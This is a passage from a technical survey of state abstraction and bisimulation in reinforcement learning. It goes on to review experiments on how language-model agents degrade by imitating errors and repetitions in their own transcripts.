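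Requiring the summary to predict rewards also rules out a summary that puts everything in a single group, if rewards vary. To avoid relying on rewards, Allen and colleagues train the summary so that one network can identify which action connects two consecutive states and another can distinguish real pairs of consecutive states from fake ones. They show that the first task alone does not guarantee a Markov summary.

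Some researchers consider bisimulation too demanding because it takes into account actions that a sensible agent would never choose. A variant compares states under only one policy, but the comparison becomes outdated when that policy changes. This is a serious drawback in imitation learning, where the demonstrator's policy produces the data and the learner's policy produces the rollouts.

### Three kinds of summary

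Ni and colleagues extend the hierarchy from states to histories, with three main levels. An observation-predictive summary predicts the reward and the next observation, and the agent can update it one step at a time. A self-predictive summary predicts the reward and its own next value, which makes it an information state. The third kind need only preserve the optimal action values. Every observation-predictive summary is also self-predictive, and every self-predictive summary preserves the optimal action values, but neither statement holds in reverse.

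A television showing random noise illustrates the difference between the top two levels. Predicting the next observation requires modelling the noise, but a self-predictive summary can leave it out if it affects nothing else.

They also prove a shortcut. If a summary predicts its own next value and yields the right action values, it already determines the expected reward:

reward = value of the action − γ × expected value of the next summary.

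An agent can therefore learn an information state by adding a single prediction task to ordinary reinforcement learning.

Ni and colleagues added between 16 and 256 random numbers to the observations of simulated robots. Agents that predicted observations deteriorated faster than agents that predicted summaries. Agents that learned only action values did worst, although they did not have to model the noise. On 20 grid-world tasks with partial observations and a reward only for success, predicting observations worked best, and predicting summaries still beat learning action values alone. Predicting clean observations apparently provides useful training when rewards are rare, so a summary that keeps more than the task needs may be easier to learn.

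### When the Markov property is unnecessary

A summary can also fail to be Markov and still support near-optimal decisions. Suppose one corridor leads to a red room and another to a blue room, and the rooms require different actions but give the same reward. An agent can merge the corridors because each action has the same value in both. The merged corridor is not Markov, since earlier history would reveal which room comes next, but the agent loses no reward by waiting until it sees the room.

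*Reducing Planning Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Abstractions* (Majeed and Hutter, 2021) develops this idea for environments in which observations and rewards may depend on the entire past. The agent groups histories, treats the groups as if they were Markov states, and averages each group's rewards and transitions to form an ordinary MDP. It then solves that MDP and follows the resulting policy in the real environment.

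Hutter showed that grouping histories into states loses little value if all histories in a group have nearly the same optimal action values. The number of groups needed has an upper limit that holds for every environment, but with four actions, γ = 0.9 and a permitted loss of 10% of the maximum value, that limit is 16 trillion.

Grouping histories by their best action and its approximate value would need far fewer groups, but a counterexample by Jan Leike showed that it can fail. Small errors from merging can make the planner choose an action that is nearly optimal for some histories in the group and terrible for others. Majeed and Hutter therefore also require all histories in a group to have the same set of nearly optimal actions. Any action the planner picks by mistake is then nearly optimal for every history in the group. In the example above, grouping with this requirement lowers the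 limit to 128,000 groups.

*Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) extends the approach to merging pairs of states and actions. Majeed's *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies when Q-learning converges on such groups. The limits on the number of groups show that a small summary exists, but the proof's construction requires the optimal values, which an agent usually lacks.

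### Two spoons of sugar

Suppose a robot has to put exactly two spoonfuls of sugar in a cup and then stop. The sugar dissolves, so the cup always looks the same. Each attempt to add a spoonful takes 20 seconds. The demonstrator never misses, but the robot spills one spoonful in ten. The reward is 1 for stopping with two spoonfuls in the cup and 0 otherwise, and there is no deadline.

| Time | Spoons in the cup | Right action | In the demonstrations? |
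|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 | Scoop | Yes |
| 20 s | 1 | Scoop | Yes |
| 40 s | 2 | Stop | Yes |
| 20 s | 0 | Scoop | No |
| 40 s | 1 | Scoop | No |
| 60 s | 2 | Stop | No |

In the demonstrations, "stop at 40 seconds" and "stop at two spoonfuls" are both right every time. But if one of the first two scoops misses, the robot that uses the clock stops with only one spoonful in the cup. It succeeds only if both scoops work, which happens 81% of the time. The robot that counts keeps scooping and always reaches two spoonfuls eventually.

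The splitting procedure for bisimulation, applied to every history the robot can reach, finds the count:

1. Put all histories in one group.
2. Stopping earns 1 if the cup holds two spoons and 0 otherwise, so split off the histories with two spoons.
3. Among the rest, scooping leads to the two-spoon group with probability 0.9 if the cup holds one spoon, and never otherwise. Split off the histories with one spoon.
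4. Scooping leads to the one-spoon group with probability 0.9 if the cup is empty. Split off those histories too.

The remaining group contains finished episodes and cups with too much sugar, none of which can earn any more reward. No further split is possible. The procedure never splits a group by time, because a cup with one spoon of sugar can earn the same future rewards after 20 seconds as after 40. If the task had a deadline, time would affect the reward, and bisimulation would keep both the spoon count and the time.

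The metric gives the same result numerically. One spoon after 20 seconds and one after 40 are at distance 0. One spoon after 40 seconds and two after 40, which the clock alone doesn't distinguish, are at distance 1, the largest possible in this task. With γ = 0.9 per attempt, their values are 0.89 and 1, a difference of only 0.11. The distance is much larger than the difference in value because stopping is rewarded in only one of the two cases.

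Training on the demonstrations cannot distinguish a summary that tracks the clock from one that tracks the count. The demonstrations contain only the top three rows of the table, in which each time goes with exactly one count, and a thousand more perfect demonstrations would repeat those rows. Any training loss calculated from the demonstrations is therefore the same for both summaries, as long as the network can represent both equally well. Adding losses for predicting the reward or the next summary does not help, because both summaries predict those perfectly too.

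Elapsed time is Markov, since 20 seconds always leads to 40. It fails only the condition on rewards, and only on histories outside the demonstrations. At 40 seconds, stopping earns 1 with two spoons in the cup and 0 with one, so any reward prediction based on elapsed time alone is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of the two cases. The true ε is therefore at least 0.5, although the ε measured on the demonstrations is 0.

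### What the guarantees leave to data

A summary that meets the conditions on every reachable history is safe to use, and one that nearly meets them leads to a bounded loss in performance. Neither result shows how to recognise such a summary from a limited set of recordings. The sugar robot needs evidence about what happens after a miss, either from demonstrations that include one or from its own attempts. Allen and colleagues similarly look to exploration to cover as much of the state space as possible, and leave open how best to explore.

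A single example of a miss breaks the tie only slightly. Suppose the data contain 1,000 perfect demonstrations and one in which the demonstrator spills a scoop and then adds two spoons. A policy that uses the clock gets one of the 3,004 decisions wrong. As with the copycat at the red light, training still favours it over a network that reads the real cue correctly only 99% of the time.

Even with good coverage, the right level of detail depends on how much data there is. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015) explain that a fine grouping discards little but has poor estimates because each group contains few examples, while a coarse grouping has better estimates of a cruder model. Their algorithm uses statistical tests to choose between candidate groupings, and its guarantee depends on the quality of the best candidate. If every candidate merges one spoon with two, the algorithm cannot repair the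 error.

Starre, Loog and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations*, also point out that guarantees on how accurately and quickly an agent can learn a model do not carry over directly when the agent learns through an abstraction and sees only groups of states. In the sugar task, the outcome of stopping at 40 seconds depends on how often the robot has spilled. If an agent recorded only the time, the reward it learned for stopping then would change as its scooping improved.

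## Learned bisimulation representations tested with distractors

Computing the exact bisimulation distance between two situations requires a complete model of the environment, which an agent learning from camera images does not have, so researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the distance. They test these networks by adding distractors, such as a video playing behind a simulated robot, and checking whether the agent still learns its task.

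### Deep Bisimulation for Control

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, introduced a method called Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC). An encoder turns each observation into a list of 50 numbers. Training takes pairs of observations and adjusts the encoder until the distance between their encodings matches a target:

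target = difference in reward + γ × W(predicted next encodings).

The loss is the squared difference between the target and the distance between the two encodings. A second network predicts the next encoding as a bell-shaped distribution, for which a version of W has a simple formula. Suppose two images show the same clear road under different clouds. The rewards are equal and the predicted futures are alike, so the target is near 0 and training pulls the two encodings together. If one image shows a wall ahead, its future rewards will differ, and training pushes the encodings apart.

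The exact metric uses the largest difference over all actions, but DBC uses only the actions the agent took, which are meant to represent its current policy. This makes training practical when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, because it is impossible to check every action for every pair of images.

The original tests of DBC used nine simulated control tasks with plain backgrounds, moving coloured circles or natural videos. With plain backgrounds, a method that reconstructs its input images generally did best. With videos, DBC did substantially better than the methods it was compared with. On a simulated highway, the DBC agent drove an average of 179 metres, compared with 123 for an agent that learned directly from the images, although the training curves came from only three runs.

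### A larger comparison

DBC became a common baseline, and later methods changed its distance formula or added other training losses. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compared DBC and four of these successors across 370 combinations of task and noise. It also included two methods that learn no distance, SAC and DeepMDP. SAC (soft actor-critic) is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm whose encoder here learns only from the rewards. DeepMDP adds one loss for predicting the reward and another for predicting the next encoding (self-prediction).

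In 20 tasks, the agent received physical measurements such as joint angles, along with irrelevant random numbers. In 14 others, it received images whose background made up at least 92% of the pixels. The table averages the scores for each task, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The noise in the first column is 32 extra inputs with a standard deviation of 8.

| Method | Learns a distance | Measurements, strong noise | Images, plain background | Images, greyscale video | Images, colour video |
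|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No | 502 | 675 | 654 | 645 |
| DeepMDP | No | 506 | 699 | 661 | 560 |
| DBC | Yes | 304 | 513 | 288 | 259 |
| DBC-normed | Yes | 642 | 692 | 481 | 470 |
| MICo | Yes | 552 | 707 | 709 | 695 |
| RAP | Yes | 469 | 801 | 726 | 618 |
| SimSR | Yes | 843 | 675 | 649 | 615 |

Earlier papers usually tested with greyscale video, which lowered SAC's score by only 21 points. A method can therefore do well on that test without any special ability to ignore distractors. Fresh random noise in every background pixel was the hardest image setting.

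SAC beat DBC on all 14 image tasks with greyscale video. Tuning may explain part of this, since the DBC paper lists a learning rate of 0.00001 for its encoder, while Luo and colleagues list 0.001 for most methods. But Luo and colleagues also cite a 2021 comparison in which a simple baseline with reward prediction and self-prediction beat DBC.

### Measuring what the encoder removes

A high score does not show that an encoder has discarded the noise, because the rest of the network may have learned to ignore it. Luo and colleagues therefore measured the encoder directly:

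1. Take an observation from one of the agent's own runs.
2. Make a copy with the same task-relevant state but different noise, and measure how far apart the two encodings are. The average of this distance is Pos.
3. Measure how far the encoding of the first observation is from that of another observation drawn at random. The average of this distance is Neg.
4. Calculate the denoising factor, (Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos).

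If changing the noise moves the encoding by 1 on average, and the encoding of a random observation is 3 away, the factor is (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. An encoder that removes all the noise scores 1, even if it also removes most of the useful information, as long as it still separates some states. The factor is therefore informative only alongside the agent's reward.

SimSR had the highest rewards and the best denoising on the tasks with physical measurements. It also uses self-prediction and rescales every encoding to a fixed length, so its distance loss may not explain these results. To check, Luo and colleagues added a similar rescaling step, layer normalisation, to the other methods on six of the tasks with strong noise. DeepMDP's average score rose from 364 to 790, slightly above SimSR's 776. Removing self-prediction from a basic version of SimSR made it perform much worse.

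They then trained a separate encoder on one loss at a time, using data that a SAC agent had collected. Encoders trained only on a distance loss removed some noise, but less than encoders trained only on self-prediction. Adding a distance loss to self-prediction generally did not improve denoising.

RAP was the strongest method on images overall, but this too is weak evidence for learned distances. Its published settings, which Luo and colleagues kept, almost switch off its distance loss. Its lead was also largest with plain backgrounds, where there was no distractor to remove.

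Most of the benefit in these tests therefore seems to come from self-prediction and normalisation. The tests cover simulated control tasks, mostly locomotion, with a single underlying learning algorithm. They evaluate learned approximations, so they are not evidence against the exact metric. Luo and colleagues prove that the exact metric assigns a distance of 0 to any two observations that differ only in irrelevant noise.

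### Rewards that rarely vary

If every reward so far has been 0, an encoder that gives every observation the same encoding makes both sides of DBC's target formula 0, so DBC's loss is also 0. Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021) point out in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* that bisimulation then merges all states until the agent first finds a reward. The agent must explore to find that reward, but the merged states cannot help it explore.

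Luo and colleagues' results on one pair of tasks fit this account. With greyscale video in the background, DBC scored 827 on swinging a pole upright when rewards were frequent and 0 when they were sparse. But it scored 732 with sparse rewards and a plain background, so sparse rewards alone do not explain the failure.

### Distances that depend on the policy

Replacing the maximum over actions with the current policy's actions removes the guarantee that the distance ignores noise. Luo and colleagues prove this with two actions that are equally good overall but give their rewards at different times. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.9 now, the other gives 1 at the next step, and γ is 0.9. Both are then worth 0.9, so an optimal policy can take the immediate reward under a blue sky and wait under a cloudy one. The immediate rewards differ by 0.9, so the policy-dependent distance between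 the two situations is at least 0.9, and the encoder has to preserve the colour of the sky.

The opposite error can also occur. If a copycat car never releases the brake and is rewarded only for moving on green, its reward is 0 whether the light is red or green, so the two situations are at distance 0 under its policy. An encoder trained on that distance can discard the light's color, which the car needs to improve. The exact metric also compares what happens if the car presses the throttle, so it assigns the two situations a positive distance.

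In practice, the rewards come from stored experience, much of it collected under earlier versions of the agent's policy. The trained distance therefore reflects a mixture of past policies. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) adds a policy-dependent distance to a model used for planning, so the theoretical problem applies there too.

### Training in several environments

A distractor that tracks the reward throughout training is harder to remove. If every training drive in light traffic is sunny and none in heavy traffic is, the sky predicts the reward as well as the traffic does. The exact metric would ignore the sky, but the recordings contain no two drives with the same traffic and different skies to learn this from. The sugar robot's clock and spoon count were correlated in the same way.

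One solution is to train in several environments in which the misleading relationship differs. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) looks for variables whose relationship to the reward stays the same across environments, then for variables that predict those, and so on until it finds no more. The later rounds are necessary because some variables affect only later rewards. When an agent balances a pole on a cart, for example, the positions determine the present reward, but the agent also needs the velocities to predict later ones.

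This procedure comes with a statistical guarantee under strong assumptions:

- All environments share the same underlying states, dynamics and rewards.
- Each observation is enough to determine the underlying state.
- Each environment results from an intervention on a single variable, and the interventions differ enough to reveal the causes.
- The relationships are linear, and the variables are already separate.

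The computation required also grows exponentially with the number of variables. For images, the team instead trained an encoder to predict rewards and what happens next while preventing a second network from identifying the environment. The second network resembles Wen and colleagues' adversary, which tried to recover the previous action.

In one experiment, an agent had to swing up a pole using a slightly noisy reading of the true state and a scaled copy of the state without noise. The copy was multiplied by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other and by 3 in the test environment. Because the copy had no noise, the agent had more reason to rely on it. Performance dropped much less in the test environment with the invariant method than with ordinary training on both training environments.

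The team also tried imitation learning, training on two camera angles and testing on a third. The error in predicting the expert's actions grew more slowly than with the alternatives. They did not report rollouts for this test, so it is unclear whether control also improved.

The same idea could expose a proxy in a history if the proxy's reliability varies between environments. Suppose the traffic light changes once per 100 steps in one set of recordings and ten times per 100 steps in another. Repeating the last action is right on 98 of 99 predictions in the first set and 89 of 99 in the second, while a policy that reads the light with 97% accuracy does equally well in both. If the light changes at the same rate in every recording, adding environments does not expose the proxy.

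### Predicting the route to an observation

Inverse models need no rewards. A one-step inverse model takes two consecutive observations and predicts the action the agent took between them. Its encoder can ignore ducks on a pond beside the agent's path, because the ducks do not reveal that action.

An encoder trained to predict actions can also ignore too much. Suppose an agent turns left or right at two junctions in a row and ends in one of four rooms. The encoder can predict each action by recording only the latest turn, so it may give the same encoding to the room reached by left-left and the room reached by right-left. In such a case, the training task rewards the encoder for storing the same information that a copycat policy uses.

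Efroni and colleagues address the merging by predicting the whole sequence of actions, which they call a path:

1. Extend each path kept so far by every possible action.
2. Follow these paths many times, choosing among them at random, and record the final observation each time.
3. Train a classifier to identify the path from that observation.
4. If the classifier finds two paths about equally likely for nearly every observation, conclude that they lead to the same place and delete one.

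In the example, the four rooms stay separate. If left-right and right-left led to the same room, the method would merge those two paths. Efroni and colleagues prove that the amount of data needed depends on the number of states the agent can influence and doesn't grow with the number of ways the ducks can be arranged.

The proof assumes that each observation reveals the underlying state, that the distractors evolve independently of the agent, and that actions have almost no random effects. The randomness can be at most 1 / (4 × states × steps), which is one in 8,000 for 100 states and 20 steps, whereas the sugar robot spills one spoonful in ten. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) notes that common methods of this kind also require an engineer to choose how many steps ahead to look, and may miss information about what the agent can control. It proposes a bisimulation-style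 distance based on actions instead of rewards.

### Why videos are an indirect test of history

Most of these experiments test visual distractors and give the agent very little history. Luo and colleagues gave their image-based agents three stacked frames. The DBC paper treats stacked frames as the full state and leaves partial observation to future work. Ni and colleagues classify DBC, DeepMDP and MICo as methods for fully observed tasks, although self-prediction itself extends to histories.

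The distractors also differ from the proxies in copycat policies because the agent's actions don't affect a background video. A brake light, the previous action and the time since the task began can all be tied to the agent's behaviour, so their relationship to the right action can change as soon as the agent takes control. An encoder that ignores background videos may still preserve all of these proxies.

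An exact bisimulation metric discards a proxy such as the brake light, but Efroni and colleagues' method may keep it because the agent controls the light and the light helps to identify the path.

An experimenter could adapt the denoising factor to test memory more directly. For the sugar robot, this would mean comparing the encodings of two histories that both end with one spoonful in the cup, one after 20 seconds and the other after 40 seconds and a spill. A large distance between the encodings would show that the memory still records the time or the spill, and the experimenter could then check in rollouts whether the policy acts on that information.

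## Language-model agents that imitate their own transcript

A language-model agent can read its last action, because its input is a written record of everything it has done, whereas the simulated walkers had to infer theirs from two frames.

A language model predicts the next token of a text, which is a word or part of a word. A surrounding program called a harness turns the model into an agent. The model writes an action, such as a command that searches a file. The harness carries it out, adds the action and its result to the text, and runs the model again. After 50 turns, the input contains 50 of the model's own actions. Designers of robot policies usually choose whether to include history, but a language-model agent gets all of it by default.

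Language models learn to continue patterns in text during pretraining. If a prompt gives three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model usually translates the fourth. This ability, called in-context learning, requires no further training. An agent's transcript has the same form as a list of examples, each pairing a situation with an action. If the transcript contains mistakes, the model may imitate them.

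*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) found a simple case of this with ten-armed gambling machines. The small model Gemma2 2B became more certain of an arm the more often that arm appeared in its input, even if the arm paid badly. The 27-billion-parameter version largely did not have this bias, but it tended to stick with the best arm it had already tried.

### Errors in earlier turns

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) used a task that requires no planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns common words whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn gives the model one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total.

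The tests used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all told to answer without showing any working. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, reaching that point would have taken 69 turns.

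Accuracy could fall because the input gets longer or because it contains mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only whether the model added the right number to the previous total, so an earlier mistake did not automatically make a later answer wrong.

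Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length alone does some harm, though less in larger models. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and using a larger model did not eliminate it. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy also fell as the researchers added errors.

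Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, behaved differently. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether all or none of their earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the right answer rather than to produce a likely continuation. They also suggest that the models may work through each turn more independently because the harness removes the working from earlier turns.

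Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. When the team deleted the reasoning from those models' earlier turns, the models stopped writing any, apparently because their history now showed only answers.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in other researchers' annotated records of failed runs. They estimate that roughly 20% of failed runs resemble it on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 48% on ALFWorld (a text simulation of household tasks), and 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop). The categories they counted include overlong plans and misjudged progress, which can have other causes. They also acknowledge that judging individual steps in these tasks is subjective.

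### Replies that resemble earlier replies

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, looked for imitation in the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes when the model writes a new one. They found that when the model wrote the tenth token of a reply, for example, it gave unusually high weight to tokens around the tenth position of its earlier replies. As the history grew, attention to the model's own replies increased, while attention to the environment's messages stayed about the same.

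This pattern is weak evidence that the model copies decisions. Agents usually reply in a fixed format, so their replies would line up position by position even if the model made each decision without copying.

Wan and colleagues compared several ways of limiting the history across eight tasks, including mazes, ALFWorld and WebShop. One method keeps only the last six rounds. Periodic clearing lets the history grow to 12 rounds, then deletes all but the latest round. A third method also clears the history but keeps a summary. The table shows average scores.

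| Model | Full history | Last six rounds | Periodic clearing | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, preference training | 59.0 | 67.4 | 72.5 | 70.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B, preference training | 47.9 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 67.5 |

The full history gave the lowest average for every model. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of imitation, because using a shorter history also removes old observations and reduces the input length.

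The preference training in the table works as follows:

1. At some point in a run, the model chooses one action from the full history and another from only the recent rounds.
2. The harness carries out the action chosen from the full history, so the run continues into the situations that this policy produces.
3. If the two actions differ, training makes the model more likely to choose the short-history action and less likely to choose the other.

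The model with the short history serves as the demonstrator does in DAgger, so the method needs neither rewards nor an expert. The method assumes that the action chosen with the short history is usually better, which is false when the agent needs a fact from before that history begins. It improved Qwen3-8B's results by 2 to 5 points but made almost no difference to Llama3.1-8B's.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, studied conversations in which a user reveals a problem piece by piece or corrects facts given earlier. They had GPT-4o rate how closely the model's final answer followed the reasoning in its previous reply. The answer usually followed that reasoning closely, and the ratings were distributed almost identically whether the final answer was right or wrong. The models therefore seem to stick to their earlier reasoning whatever its quality.

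GPT-4o also attributed 70% to 90% of the wrong final answers to earlier replies rather than to a new mistake in the last turn. The team had selected problems that the model usually solved when given all the information at once. This selection excluded most failures caused by lack of ability, so earlier replies probably account for a smaller share of wrong answers in ordinary conversations.

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* uses reinforcement learning that rewards an answer partly for how likely the original model would be to give it after reading all the correct information in a single message. The reference is again the model without the misleading history. The paper reports that this method beat standard fine-tuning and that training on mathematics also helped with code.

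### The same state with different histories

Agents with many errors in their history fail more often, but hard tasks cause both errors and failures. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, first measured this association in Qwen3-8B's runs on ALFWorld. The model succeeded in 40.1% of runs without failed actions, but in only 6.7% of runs where failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the text.

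They then ran a matched-history test. They stopped runs a quarter or half of the way through and resumed each one with different versions of its history, keeping the state of the simulated house and the number of actions left the same. One version added one to three failed actions that had no effect on the house, along with their error messages. Another added the same number of neutral turns of the same length. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with the unaltered history.

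| Turns inserted | Point of resumption | Failed turns | Neutral turns | Extra loss from failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | −4.7 | −0.9 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −4.3 | −2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 25% | −5.7 | −3.8 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 50% | −6.0 | −3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 25% | −8.2 | −5.6 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 50% | −8.8 | −5.9 | 2.9 |

This is good causal evidence that a record of failure hurts performance in this environment, since the house, the remaining actions and the length of the text were all matched. But the effect is modest, and in most rows at least half of the loss also occurs with neutral turns. Much of the original 33-point gap probably reflects harder tasks, though the comparison with natural runs is rough because the test added at most three failures to a run.

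The extra loss also does not grow with the number of failures. If the agent were treating failed actions as examples, three would probably have more effect than one. The test measured whether the agent succeeded, not whether it repeated the inserted actions, so distraction by the error messages could explain the loss just as well as imitation.

Deleting one failed turn from the transcript raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and deleting two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points. These figures come from different sets of runs, and deletion also shortens the transcript, so the larger gain is hard to interpret.

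*The Cost of Failure* also gives ALFWorld results for newer models, though only as associations:

| Model | Success without errors | Success with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.5% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78.1% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.2% | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.5% | 20.6% |

### Repeating a call that has just failed

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured repetition in six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) from the SmolLM2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families. The models called tools in a simulated office to look up contacts or create calendar events. Gumaan compared the probability of a particular faulty call before and after the transcript recorded that the call had failed.

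The faulty call's average probability among four possible calls rose from 0.06 to 0.54. If the model had always chosen its most likely next token, it would have reproduced the faulty call exactly in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it.

To find out why, Gumaan also tested a transcript with the same call followed by a neutral message, "Call recorded." This splits the change in the call's log-probability into two parts:

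total change = change from having the call in the text + change from marking it as failed.

The call's presence accounted for 83% of the total. In the office tasks, the error message also made repetition slightly more likely, perhaps because it named the tool and the argument again. In a second test, on repairing short programs, error messages made repetition slightly less likely, but the presence of the faulty program increased it by far more.

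This test makes the record look worse than it is in practice. Gumaan made the faulty calls by altering correct ones, so that every model faced the same mistakes. The models were already unlikely to write those calls, so the record could do little to make them less likely. In an agent's own runs, the model itself chose the call that failed.

Gumaan also let Qwen2.5-0.5B act freely on 24 office tasks, with several ways of recording failures.

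| Treatment of a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed actions that repeat an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and the error message | 42% | 31% |
| Keep both and add an instruction not to repeat | 58% | 24% |
| Replace the call with a description of the failure | 33% | 16% |
| Delete the failed turn | 33% | 80% |
| Keep both and block the model from writing that call again | 42% | 8% |

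Deleting the failed turn led to by far the most repetition. The model always chose its most likely next token, so it made the same call when given the same input. Keeping the failed turn reduced repetition from 80% to 31%, even though seeing the call's words encourages the model to copy them. Replacing the call with a description removes those words but keeps the information that something went wrong.

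The instruction not to repeat was the only change that clearly improved success, yet it had no clear effect on repetition. Changes that did reduce repetition did not clearly help the model solve more tasks. This experiment used only 24 tasks and one very small model, and Gumaan does not claim to explain the result. Within each model family, larger models tended to repeat less, but the study cannot show whether the tendency disappears in models many times larger.

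### What an agent loses when the harness deletes history

In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on a larger model. They took 300 histories from Qwen3-8B's runs on CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many tool calls, and made a copy of each without the record of the latest completed call. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

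Long runs do not fit in a model's input, so harnesses replace older turns with summaries. *DeLoop* counts a loop whenever an agent repeats a call and gets the same result. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history, and in 57.3% when the harness summarised the history at about 4,000 tokens.

Missing records do not explain every loop. In a quarter of the runs with summaries, the model repeated a call that still appeared word for word in its input. Adding a list of past actions to the summaries hardly helped.

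Gemini 3.1 Pro looped less than the other Gemini models in the comparison when it had its full history, but it looped 2.9 times as often in runs with summaries. The harness made summaries only in longer runs, which have more chances to loop, so the increase may overstate the effect of summarising. The model failed 48% of the summarised runs that contained a loop and 12% of those that didn't.

The value of the full history also varies by task. In Wan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini did best on average with periodic clearing, but it scored higher with the full history on ALFWorld (62.0 against 54.5) and WebShop (45.5 against 39.8). In the maze, the full history lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 83.0 to 39.0.

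In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, keeping only the most recent turns helped Gemma3-12B stay accurate for longer. The model doesn't need the older turns because, given the fixed dictionary, the latest total is a Markov state. An agent that searches a large program for a bug has no such compact state unless someone writes one for it.

Another option is to delete only the model's own earlier replies. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, running Qwen3-4B, a distilled 8B version of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2 on real conversations. In one conversation, a user asked for code that plotted data with one method and later asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting that did not suit the new method when it could see its earlier reply, but wrote correct code when that reply was removed.

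Replacing each of the model's earlier replies with a one-sentence summary often gave answers that GPT-5 judged to be as good as those given with the full history. Deleting the replies but keeping the user's messages lowered quality modestly, and deleting the user's earlier messages too lowered it substantially. In these chats, 36.4% of the later requests made sense on their own, whereas an agent's next action is more likely to depend on what its earlier actions revealed.

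### Similarities to copycat behaviour and differences from it

An agent repeating its last call is the closest match to copycat behaviour. The previous call is in the input and makes the same call more likely, and each repetition adds another copy to the input. When Gumaan recorded the same failed call twice instead of once, the probability of repeating it rose further. Some agents then loop until they run out of turns, much as the copycat car stays stopped after the light turns green.

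Self-conditioning is a looser match. In the running-total task, the correct answer usually changes at every turn, and the models make new mistakes instead of repeating one action. Sinha and colleagues compare this to drifting towards a personality that makes errors. Ortega and colleagues' idea that a learner misreads its own actions as evidence may fit better. A text full of wrong totals suggests a careless author, so a likely continuation would be careless too.

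The shortcut also has a different origin in language models. A cloned driving policy learns to repeat actions from recordings in which repetition was nearly always right, whereas a language model learns to continue patterns from text in general. The same ability lets the model learn from good examples in a prompt, so engineers would not want to remove it altogether.

None of these experiments compares an agent trained with history to one trained on the same demonstrations without it, so they cannot test for the usual sign of a spurious proxy. They show that history can harm an agent, but not that the harm comes from a proxy learned from demonstrations.

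Language-model agents' transcripts often record that an action failed, whereas a cloned driver can't learn from a speed reading that it was wrong to stop. But an agent may not use this information well. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) placed the same wrong claim either in a model's own reasoning or in text labelled as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The models rarely pointed out the error in their own reasoning, but did so much more often when the label named another source. Relabelling the claim didn't necessarily improve the answers, because the models often reached the right answer without mentioning the error.

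Reinforcement learning, unlike cloning, gives the agent practice in situations that its own mistakes create. Results from the Qwen3 thinking models suggest that this can help, but it does not always reduce the number of failures in the history. In *The Cost of Failure*, rewarding Qwen3-8B only for completing ALFWorld tasks raised the average share of failure text from 6.7% to 8.7%, and success stayed at about 31%. With an added reward for actions that the environment could carry out, the share fell to 2.8% and success rose to 41.2%. That training reduces mistakes directly, so the gain may not come from a cleaner history.

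The most recent models in these experiments include GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026, and the most controlled experiments used much smaller models.

### Expert corrections of the agent's own runs

During training, an agent that imitates an expert's transcripts rarely sees a history containing the kind of mistakes it makes itself. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how far such agents drift from the expert by converting partial transcripts from software tasks into lists of numbers and comparing the agents' transcripts with the expert's at each turn. The gap between them rose sharply between about turns 10 and 30 and then kept growing.

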